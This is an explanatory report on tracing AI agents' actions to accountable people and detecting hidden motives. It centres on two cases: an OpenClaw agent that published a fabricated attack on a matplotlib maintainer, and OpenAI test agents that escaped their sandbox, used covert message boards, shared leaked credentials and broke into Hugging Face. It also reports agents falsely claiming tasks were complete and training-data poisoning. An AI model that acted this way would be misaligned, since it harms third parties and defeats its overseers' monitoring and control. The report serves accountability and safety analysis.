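# Tracing AI agents' actions to accountable parties and ruling out hidden motives

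## What it means to trace an agent's action, and what a hidden motive is

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. The model reads the result of each step and picks the next, so the system acts on the world as well as producing text. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, buy goods and move data, often with nobody approving each step. When an agent does harm, the people affected want to know who is accountable and what the agent was trying to do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) reports that lawyers, former officials and technologists who met in Washington in 2025 agreed that our ability to tell who is acting, for whom and with what intent is still very limited.

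The word "agent" has so many rival meanings that *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) calls for a new definition. A workable one, from *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), is an AI system that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent also deals directly with the outside world. It can also work from incomplete instructions, which ordinary software cannot do. The question of motive arises because somebody or something has to fill the gaps in those instructions.

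One product may run as thousands of copies at once. Chan and colleagues use "agent instance" for a single copy that runs for a particular user and has its own history, memory and tools. Two instances of the same model can serve different people and behave differently, so a victim can learn very little from the model's name alone.

### The parties around an agent

In an invented case, a furniture shop pays a software firm for an agent that chases unpaid invoices. The agent emails a customer's employer and falsely says the customer is under investigation for fraud, and the customer loses a promotion.

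Five parties are involved in that email. The developer trained the language model. The vendor hosts the model and logs which account made each call to it. The developer and vendor are often the same company, but a vendor can also host an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published for anyone to run. The software firm is the operator, which started the agent and controls its instructions and tools. The shop is the user, which gives the agent its task. The customer is the affected third party, who never chose to deal with an agent.

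In practice, one company can fill several roles and several companies can share one, as Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper. If the shop wrote half of the agent's instructions, it would be partly an operator. Lawyers are used to a principal and an agent acting for that principal, so the developer is the new party for them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes the developer as a "third person in the room".

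### The chain from an action to a person

Attribution means linking an action to the agent instance that took it, then to the account the instance ran under, and then to the legal person behind the account. The last step matters because AI agents are not legal entities, so nobody can sue or fine them. Chan and colleagues compare this link to a car's licence plate, which lets the authorities find a driver without displaying the driver's name. Engineers are now building similar identity schemes for agents. Without such a scheme, investigators have to trace each step afterwards, and any step can fail.

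The first step is to trace the email to an instance. If the invoice agent, a marketing tool and the shop's bookkeeper all send mail with the same credentials, the mail server records the message but not which of them wrote it. Shared credentials are common enough that SC Media's *The hidden identity challenge of agentic AI* treats them as a standard obstacle to investigation. The commentary also raises the problem of short-lived agents, which finish a task and shut down before anyone notices trouble. Investigators can't interview these instances as they could an employee, so they have only what the organisation happened to save.

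A name in a log may also be false. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household whose AI assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. Three months later, the FBI calls about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. The small helper models that did part of the work no longer exist, and the log contains the name of a "Claude" build that nobody claims. Starting a new instance under a borrowed name takes almost no effort, whereas stealing a human identity takes some.

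The link from instance to account fails for a different reason: the evidence is split between two parties, and neither knows what to ask the other for. Suppose the agent wrote from a free webmail address it had opened itself. The employer has the email but can't see the model calls behind it. The vendor has the model calls, with an account attached to each, but can't see what the agent did with the output. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this the observability gap. If the operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, there is no vendor and so no vendor's log.

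Finally, an account may not lead to a person. Some online services can identify only a pseudonymous user. In the invented case, the vendor could name the software firm at once, but if the firm serves four hundred shops through one account, only the firm's records would identify the shop. Even a name may not be much use. Arbel and colleagues list common obstacles: the person is dead, abroad, penniless or impossible to find.

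The available figures on how often these links fail come mostly from companies that sell products to fix the problem. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Labs, part of a security vendor. Only 12.5% said they could consistently follow an agent's path from first instruction to outcome, and more than six in ten thought that reconstructing one agent's previous day would take hours or days of manual work. The respondents were describing agents inside their own organisations, where they control the logs, while an outsider such as the customer in the example starts with much less information.

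Chocron and colleagues say that agents are no more anonymous than humans, since they use the same accounts and networks and leave the same sorts of trace. Investigators with legal powers can follow a single incident to its source by the usual means. Chocron and colleagues worry about the volume of incidents, because each one needs its own inquiry across several organisations and agents can produce them faster than people can investigate.

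### Cause, accountability and purpose

Even if the chain holds and everyone agrees which instance sent the email, we still need to find out what caused the action, who is accountable for it, and why the agent did it. People often treat these as one question.

The cause might be a clerk's note, "fraud?", filed under the wrong customer, together with a line in the agent's instructions about applying firm pressure. That would explain the email but not settle who must answer for it. Shavit and colleagues give an example in which a user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept the power to spend, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent, so each can blame the others.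 The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) also warns of failures that arise when agents from different organisations interact and that no single organisation's controls cover. Whether the law then leaves a gap in responsibility is a separate dispute.

Someone can be held accountable for an agent's action even if nobody knows the agent's purpose. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts infer legal intent from conduct, impute it from one party to another, and sometimes treat it as a useful fiction, so it has never been a simple description of someone's inner state. On that view, a court could make the shop pay even if nobody knew what the agent was trying to do. It is also possible to know the agent's purpose without knowing who is accountable. If an anonymous operator left the agent's transcript,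 the stored record of its inputs, reasoning and tool calls, on a public server, everyone could read why the email went out, but the customer would still have no one to sue.

Arbel and colleagues make a similar distinction between "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a human, and "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals. Thick identity would let the law aim penalties at the right unit. They illustrate the need for thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna takes the blame for everything Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behaviour. Whether or not courts should penalise software, finding an agent's owner does not reveal the agent's goals.

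### Where a hidden goal can come from

A hidden goal is an aim that shapes an agent's actions but that the agent does not disclose to those it works for. An agent has an aim if it keeps steering towards some outcome and changes its methods when something gets in the way, whether or not it is conscious. Arbel and colleagues trace an agent's goals to six inputs: the data it learned from, the examples and rewards meant to give it good values, the rewards for solving tasks with checkable answers, the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, and the environment it works in. No single person controls all six. An agent can acquire a hidden goal in four main ways.

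The simplest hidden motive is an instruction that the operator keeps from the user. For example, the software firm might also sell a service for settling disputes, and have told the invoice agent to make disputes worse. The shop sees the emails but not the instruction. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) considers a commercial system of several cooperating agents in which the company has assigned one agent to waste tokens, the units of text by which vendors usually bill. Customers can watch the agents cooperate but cannot see their assigned roles. In both cases, a person knows the hidden goal.

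If a hidden motive is a by-product of training, perhaps nobody knows about it. Training rewards some outputs and discourages others, and the model generalises from those examples in ways that its developer may not foresee. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a puppy that learns not to urinate in the living room and concludes that the bedroom is fine. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a stranger case, in which models that researchers had trained further to write insecure computer code went on to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. This effect was unintended, but it does not establish a hidden goal, because the models gave the advice openly and bad advice on many subjects need not serve any one aim. To show a hidden goal, an investigator needs evidence that the agent consistently pursues an aim that it does not disclose.

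Somebody may also plant a goal on purpose. An insider at the developer could alter the training, and an outsider could try to slip text into the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents can make a model produce unwanted outputs in response to a particular prompt, and that the model's size seems to matter little. That figure is for planting a reaction to a trigger. It does not necessarily apply to an aim that persists over a long task, which is harder to plant.

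An agent can also take on the aims or excuses of other agents it deals with, because it reads their messages much as it reads anything else. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies, documents unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another, as well as agents obeying people who did not own them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives an example from the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents reasoned that they should carry on because of "peers doing it". In the invented case, a debt collector's agent might have persuaded the shop's agent that employers have a right to know. No person at either company would have chosen that aim, and the shop's agent might never mention where it came from.

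### Opaque decisions and concealed ones

An agent's action can be unexplained without having a hidden goal behind it. A decision is opaque when no one can say what the reasons for it were, and the cause is often mundane. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026) imagines an agent that helped a lender judge applications for eighteen months before a better model replaced it. Two years later, a rejected applicant's lawyer asks for the reasons. The refusal is on file, but the reasons depended on the model version, prompt, data and policy in force that day, and the lender has deleted these in a routine cleanup, with no intent to conceal anything.

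Other decisions are hard to understand because people look for the wrong kind of reason. Analysts who track hostile groups usually reconstruct motives from ideology, money or politics. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that this approach fails when somebody has specified an agent's objective badly, because the agent's behaviour can be coherent given that objective and still baffle an analyst trained on human motives.

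Asking an agent why it acted is not a reliable way to identify a hidden motive. Shavit and colleagues warned that an agent asked to justify an action afterwards is likely to make up a plausible explanation. Such an explanation is false, but it does not necessarily conceal anything. In some cases in *Agents of Chaos*, agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. A false report like this is as consistent with a mistake as with deception, and telling them apart would take more evidence, such as whether the errors always favoured the same outcome.

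The word "concealed" makes this harder because it can mean either buried or deliberately kept secret. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses it in the first sense when it separates explicit agency, which engineers build visibly by wrapping a model in a loop, from implicit agency, where drives are "concealed" in the system's deeper structure. A buried drive can still meet the definition of a hidden goal, since the agent fails to disclose it either way, but an agent that cannot report an aim differs from one that could and does not. Better record-keeping would have saved the lender's reasons, but it is a weaker remedy against concealment because the agent writes part of the record.

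### Two kinds of ghost agent

Security firms use "ghost agent" for an agent that keeps working after the employee who created it has left. 1Kosmos, which sells identity software, tells a story about Sam from procurement, who built an agent to order equipment. Three months after Sam leaves, the agent orders 500 laptops for $340,000, and the company learns that it exists when the supplier calls to confirm. NHI Mgmt Group, which specialises in machine identity security, explains that the IT department closes a departing employee's accounts, but the agent logs in with its own key or token, which other systems still accept. Periodic access reviews also miss the agent because they go through a list of people.

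There is some evidence that companies neglect their agents on a large scale. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that Arrakis Security examined thousands of its customers' agents over twelve weeks and found that about 76% of the enabled ones had not run for 60 days. About a quarter of the dormant agents would still start on an unsigned request from outside the organisation. An idle agent may still have an owner, though, and some of these run only once a quarter. LevelBlue's *From Shadow IT to GhostOps* uses a related term, "GhostOps", for unauthorised agents that appear inside a company, do some work and vanish, leaving only their results.

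By extension, the phrase fits an agent with concealed aims. Its owner may still be on the payroll and easy to reach, and may have approved every permission it holds, without knowing what it is pursuing. For example, an invoice agent might secretly stir up disputes, a purpose its owner would not recognise. Sam's agent had lost its owner, but it was clearly ordering equipment, as Sam had built it to do. An agent could be a ghost in both senses, lacking an owner and concealing its aims.

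Any action by an AI agent raises two questions. The first is whether anyone can trace the action to a person or organisation that can be held accountable for it. The second is whether anyone can establish what the agent was trying to achieve and rule out an aim it did not disclose.

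## The matplotlib agent whose owner was never named

In February 2026, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Ten months later, the public still does not know who ran the agent and can only guess why it attacked him. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Most of the evidence comes from his own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), and its three sequels. He was both the victim and the investigator, but he published the activity data and set out the evidence against the explanation he favours.

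### The rejection and the attack

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets anyone run an agent on their own computer with the language model of their choice. OpenClaw stores its data on that computer, with no central server between user and agent, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). The makers of OpenClaw therefore could not turn the agent off. A text file, SOUL.md, sets out each agent's personality. The agent reads it at the start of every session and can rewrite it.

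The agent had an account on GitHub, the website where matplotlib's maintainers keep its code and discuss changes. In the second week of February it opened a pull request (a proposed code change) meant to make the code slightly faster. Willison (2026) points out that the request was for a task labelled "Good first issue". Matplotlib sets such tasks aside for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing this one up than he would have needed to make the change himself. The project also requires a human who understands the code to take responsibility for each contribution. Shambaugh closed the request. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

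On 11 February the agent published a post of about 1,100 words on its own website, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it from the matplotlib discussion. In it, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice and blamed his decision on insecurity. The agent had searched his past contributions for hypocrisy and the web for personal details, and had made some facts up. It later apologised, but the post stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

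Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to contact him, anonymously if they liked, and to prove they controlled it by posting a unique key on one of its accounts. For days nobody did. Meanwhile, the news site Ars Technica published a story about the attack that included AI-generated quotations falsely attributed to him. It retracted the story and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh observed that readers knew whom to blame at Ars Technica and could press for a correction, but had nobody to press about MJ Rathbun.

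### What the operator disclosed

The operator came forward six days after the attack in an anonymous post on the agent's blog. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had told it to find projects, fix bugs, open pull requests and answer comments on a schedule it managed itself. It was also told to blog often so that the operator could follow its work without getting messages.

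The operator said they supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. (In The Shamblog's copy of the denial, one clause reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably with a "not" missing.) After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator's post included an apology, which The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The post did not explain why the agent had kept running for six more days.

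The operator had also switched between models from several vendors, so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing. A search of the vendors' logs might still have found an account.

Nobody appears to have identified the operator since. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists an "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun". Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) write in *No One to Blame* that the operator was unidentifiable "for over a week", but the anonymous post did not reveal who the operator was. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

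### Three explanations and their odds

Shambaugh's best forensic evidence came from GitHub's public record of the account, which a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract. It showed activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. Hardly anyone could keep that up by hand, so software was almost certainly operating the account. The agent published its attack eight hours in, and the record can't show whether somebody sent the software an instruction shortly before then.

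Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without its operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

He points first to the speed of the work as evidence of autonomy. The agent researched and published two posts of around a thousand words each, with obvious factual errors, faster than a person could have. The prose had the usual marks of AI text, but the operator's later post had spelling mistakes, a wandering argument and curly apostrophes, which suggest that a person typed it in a word processor. The agent had also been blogging before the dispute. This evidence makes a human impostor less likely, but one would expect all of it even if the operator had sent a one-line order to write the post, so it does little to show who had the idea.

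The evidence against such an order is weaker. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator were a troll. The attack stayed online after the apology, which suggests that no one was monitoring the site. Nobody had much reason to expect the post to spread, and the operator eventually came forward. The agent also wrote on GitHub that guidance about arguing with maintainers came only after the incident, but it claimed to have deployed itself too, and Shambaugh advises against relying much on the comment.

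Shambaugh's case for a directed attack starts with the operator, who is anonymous and whose story nobody can verify. The operator could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours, and no outsider has logs of anything beyond its GitHub activity. They might have wanted attention or money, or enjoyed trolling. A cryptocurrency named RATHBUN appeared an hour or two after the story took off on the forum Hacker News, though Shambaugh thinks strangers probably created it. One commenter on his blog doubted that the agent had acted on its own because the attack's tone was so different from that of its other posts.

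The impostor theory draws on the novelty of this kind of attack and on activity at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had opened in January. Shambaugh cites an estimate from an early Tsinghua University study that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity there. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* was also sceptical, calling MJ Rathbun an "alleged" AI agent. But the Moltbook figure may include people who merely prompted real agents, and it comes from a different site.

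Shambaugh based these odds on his own judgement rather than calculating them from data. His 5% for an impostor looks about right, or even too high given the 59 hours. The gap between 75% and 20% is less certain, since it depends a lot on how far one believes an operator who had good reason to play down their part.

### Why the instruction file did not settle the motive

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. The line "Your a scientific programming God!" appeared near the top, followed by advice to have strong opinions, to champion free speech and not to "stand down". The file contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training, and even included the rule "Don't be an asshole."

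Shambaugh considers two histories of the file, without giving separate odds for each. The operator may have written it more or less as published, in which case the attack was a predictable result of carelessness. The misspelt lines do look human. Alternatively, the agent may have gradually rewritten the file until its character had drifted far from the original. OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to make such edits, and many of the lines read like AI prose. The operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech were added, and said the agent had spent time early on reading what other agents wrote on Moltbook. But the file also contained an instruction to tell the user about any change, so the operator should have heard about edits. Shambaugh suspects a mixture, with some lines from the operator and others from the agent.

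A history of edits would help decide between these, and Shambaugh had asked for one before the operator appeared, but the operator released only a single text. Outsiders cannot confirm that it is genuine. The agent posted a nearly identical copy, without the last few lines, but this is weak corroboration because the operator could upload to the same blog.

Even if SOUL.md is genuine and the operator had published every edit, it would contain only standing instructions. It would look the same whether or not the operator had sent a message that night telling the agent to attack Shambaugh. The file makes the attack easier to understand under either of Shambaugh's main explanations, so it does little to show which is right. Determining that would require the agent's transcript, including the operator's messages. The public also doesn't know which model wrote the attack.

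*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of suspected scheming by AI systems, lists the post as a manipulative attempt to get the code accepted. That is plausible, since the agent did urge readers to judge code on its merits. But the post fits equally well with an agent playing a slighted genius, roughly the role SOUL.md gave it, with no plan to change the maintainers' decision. Shambaugh suggested early on that the agent might have treated the rejection as an attack on its identity. Without the transcript, these explanations are guesses based on the post's wording.

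### Schiavi's answerability chain

Adam Schiavi, a neurocritical care doctor and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, discusses the case in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*. He worries about "responsibility laundering", where people escape blame for an agent's actions by saying the agent did it. He argues that giving AI systems legal personhood would make this excuse official, because an agent can produce an apology but can't bear a punishment or repair the damage.

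The matplotlib operator made much the same excuse without any change in the law, writing that they did not know why MJ Rathbun had "decided" to post the takedown. The agent also offered a defence in a GitHub comment. It argued that a boss who corrects an employee only afterwards bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand, which seems backwards.

Schiavi's alternative has four parts. An "authority envelope" limits what an agent may do, to whom and with what data, and sets out when it must stop or ask. A publicly named "human-of-record" authorises those limits and remains answerable even if the agent exceeds them. That person has "interrupt authority", an absolute right to pause or disable the agent. An "answerability chain" traces any action back to the person who authorised it, so that others can find out who set the agent's scope, who could have prevented the action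 and who must answer for it.

Only the envelope, meaning the limits on what the agent could do without approval, could have prevented the attack. The operator could have let the agent blog freely about code but required operator approval for any post about a named person. The publishing software would have had to enforce that limit, since another line in SOUL.md might have worked no better than "Don't be an asshole" did. But the operator would have had to set this up, and wanted the agent to stop asking.

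The operator could have stopped the agent at any time but left it running for six days, so interrupt authority would have added nothing. Shambaugh lacked a way to reach the operator.

With a human-of-record and a working chain, the person the agent attacked would have known who operated it. He could have demanded a correction on the first day, and the operator could not have waited to see how the story developed. It would also have mattered less whether the agent acted alone, because under Schiavi's rule the human answers for it either way, whatever a court might decide about a careless operator's liability. But the chain would not have explained the attack, because it leads to the person who authorised the agent, and that person says they do not know why it happened.

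Nguyen and colleagues are more pessimistic about accountability. They argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make it unachievable, however hard anyone tries, until the arrangement changes. They used OpenClaw's documentation, a security analysis and Shambaugh's account to check it for twenty such conditions, and detected seventeen. They are right that nobody could compel an answer. But there was always a person who could have answered, and only their name was missing, which a fairly modest rule could have supplied.

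The maintainers could not have enforced such a rule by themselves. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compared the AI policies of six open-source organisations and found that only matplotlib's both explicitly banned agents and set penalties. Its maintainers may ban offenders and report them to GitHub. The policy kept the code out, but it gave Shambaugh no power outside the project to take down a blog or demand the owner's name. SymPy, a mathematics library to which the agent also submitted code that week, based its policy on the assumption that a responsible human was behind every contribution. A proposed amendment to cover autonomous agents failed in March.

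GitHub was much better placed because it hosted the agent's account and, judging by the web address, its blog, and could have suspended both. It could also have required a verified person behind any account that an agent operates. Manita and Amari recommend that platforms verify agents' identities and let users report autonomous agents as a separate category. A banned operator could publish the next attack somewhere else, but the agent would lose access to the projects where it found its targets.

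The check would have to identify a real person. Moltbook ties each agent to an account on the social network X, but it accepts unverified accounts, so tracing an agent may lead only to another pseudonym. Many human contributors to open-source projects use pseudonyms for good reasons. Schiavi's demand for a public name could expose an operator to the sort of witch hunt that Shambaugh wanted to avoid. GitHub could instead keep the name on file and disclose it only under a legal order. Shambaugh would then have needed a court's help to learn the name, but he could have sent a complaint through GitHub on the day of the attack.

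## The Hugging Face intrusion: how OpenAI's agents were traced

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained the models, hosted them and started the agents, so it was the developer, vendor and operator. Although it also had transcripts of what the agents did, OpenAI didn't realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

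The public account of the tracing comes almost entirely from the two companies. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent study of the agents' behaviour, but the study did not cover OpenAI's investigation.

### Warning signs in May and June

OpenAI had cut many of its agents off from the internet during training and testing, according to the technical report it released on 26 August. The agents could still reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet.

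OpenAI staff noticed parts of this three times. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents getting internet access against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents overloaded Artifactory and it went down. Responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it. They revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents were back on the internet with a new message board.

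According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although some of their colleagues had known about it for more than a month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the technical report's admission that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. OpenAI's post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have". The stronger wording seems right, since the responders in June had already identified both the test and the message board.

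### The break-in and the week after it

The table combines the two companies' accounts of July.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 July | Agents regain internet access and find Hugging Face users' credentials. No one at OpenAI notices. | Unaware |
| 11–13 July | ExploitGym runs continue. | Agents run code on 41 servers and copy private code and data. Hugging Face detects them and shuts them out. |
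| 16 July | Learns of the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement | Announces the break-in and says it does not know which model the attacker used |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | Still looking for the attacker |
| 19 July | Gets an alert about odd use of credentials in its own network and starts stopping the ExploitGym runs | Still looking for the attacker |
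| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts Hugging Face | Replies that it has already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | Publicly admits that its models were responsible | Working with OpenAI |

Security Affairs cites a Reuters report that the two companies did not discuss the break-in until about 20 July, and that the FBI had heard about it before OpenAI noticed anything. This is compatible with the 17 July message, which OpenAI sent as a possible victim.

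In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". The team did find the activity in OpenAI's own network on 19 July, but it needed a conversation with Hugging Face to establish that the agents responsible had also carried out the break-in there.

### What each company could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, from which staff reconstructed a timeline and identified the credentials the attacker had touched. They could tell that software had carried out the attack, apparently using a tool built for security research, but they did not know whose software it was. They considered that the model might be a hosted one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight one with no restrictions. They did not mention the possibility that an AI company's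 own test had escaped containment.

The visible evidence pointed to people who had nothing to do with the intrusion. The agents logged in with credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and they worked from an application that an unrelated customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. Some of the third parties' roles remained unclear even after OpenAI's admission. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July and had to correct its details about third parties three days later. ExploitGym's creators had taken no part in OpenAI's test, and an unknown third party had set up the application on Modal.

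Hugging Face had an advantage over most victims because, while stopping the attack, it recovered some of the agents' own logs from the machine on Modal. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Investigators matched these actions with Hugging Face's platform logs and found that some were submissions to an evaluation. In hindsight, the submissions were a strong clue, though the summary does not give the date when anyone recognised this.

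OpenAI had the other half of the evidence because it was running the agents itself. It did not face the usual observability gap and could see the results of the agents' actions as well as the model calls. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "We're attacking third-party HF [Hugging Face] using leaked token", but no one read this at the time. OpenAI used software to monitor the chain of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but had not applied it to this test.

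After 16 July, OpenAI also knew who the victim was and that the attacker was a group of autonomous agents, apparently built on a security-research tool. OpenAI had been running agents on a hacking test that same weekend. Searching their transcripts for "Hugging Face" would probably have revealed the connection before 20 July, though it might also have returned some harmless results, since the site is a common source of models and data. OpenAI does not explain in its published account why nobody ran this search.

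### Hosted models refused the forensic work

Hugging Face wanted AI to read the log because people would have needed days. It first tried leading models from commercial vendors it did not name. The analysis required submitting many real attack commands, and the vendors' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours and did not send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

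Willison considers this the strongest case so far that unequal access to models harms security. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises companies to test their forensic tools on real attack material before they need them and to keep a local model ready. OpenAI has since accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work. The programme is useful for companies that join in advance, but a victim may not have time to apply during an attack.

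The refusals don't seem to have delayed the attribution by much. Hugging Face quickly found another model, and reading its own log faster could not have shown which model the agents were running on, because that information was in OpenAI's records.

### How the two investigations met

The alert of 19 July concerned Artifactory, and OpenAI had no reason at first to connect it with Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's security team discovered that the agents had been storing files in an account on an outside service that the technical report calls "Organization 1". Some of these files contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its own investigators knew the attacker had taken those two. Willison (2026) names this as his favourite detail of the affair in *Now we have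 a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

The matching credentials showed only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident, since many people can obtain leaked credentials. But Hugging Face had also found in its records the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. All three matches together would be hard to explain as coincidence.

There is no longer serious doubt that the agents were OpenAI's. Hugging Face has published its own reconstruction of the intrusion, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, have studied about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. Earlier, when OpenAI's word was the main evidence, SANS Internet Storm Center sensibly advised readers to treat the company's July announcement sceptically, partly because a story about a model escaping and hacking a partner also advertises the model's abilities.

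The argument over responsibility continued after the admission. The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who objected that describing an agent as acting on its own deflects some criticism from the company. He pointed out that people at OpenAI had decided to switch off the safeguards. Both descriptions can be true, since nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI chose the conditions under which they did.

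### If OpenAI had not looked

OpenAI found the connection partly by luck. According to its technical report, the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network was separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert on 19 July, and OpenAI might never have searched the files that contained the credentials.

Hugging Face's own investigation would probably have succeeded, but it could have taken much longer than a week. The company had the server name, had hired forensic specialists and had reported the break-in to law enforcement. But the public record does not show whether it had recognised the server as OpenAI's before the two companies spoke. A server name is also ambiguous evidence, because attackers often route traffic through other victims' machines. Hugging Face would still have needed OpenAI to check its own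 transcripts and answer honestly.

OpenAI missed other activity by its agents until outsiders found it. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes malicious activity on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's employees learned their AI was behind it only after the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, discovered the activity. The same group reported that OpenAI's agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months, according to Fortune (2026). Willison counted about 13,000 edits by the agents in one week in June, while a human moderator was trying to clean up after them.

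In September, researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what OpenAI's report described. There is no evidence that the agents got in that time. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching them in May could have prevented the July break-in.

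The outside experts who reviewed this evidence compared it with the known behaviour of OpenAI's agents. One of them, Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne, said it matched "to a tee". Such comparisons are easier now than in early July because OpenAI and Hugging Face have since described that month's attack in detail. A resemblance is weaker evidence than a transcript, since another company's agents might behave similarly.

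### Why shared credentials identify a group

OpenAI gave many of its agents the same login for Artifactory because they all needed it for the same purpose. The login therefore identified only the group, which was enough for responders to trace suspicious activity to the ExploitGym test in June. But the group was large. METR and Redwood Research later identified about 1,200 agents on the message board, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

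The agents then made tracing harder by sharing the credentials they found. On 10 July, one of them posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on the message board for others to use. After that, several agents could appear under the same account in Hugging Face's logs, and one agent could appear under several accounts. Agents also created their own administrator accounts, and OpenAI removed 22 of these on 20 July. OpenAI had withdrawn the shared Artifactory login from new work after the outage, but the agents found a way to post messages without logging in, so these posts were not tied to any account.

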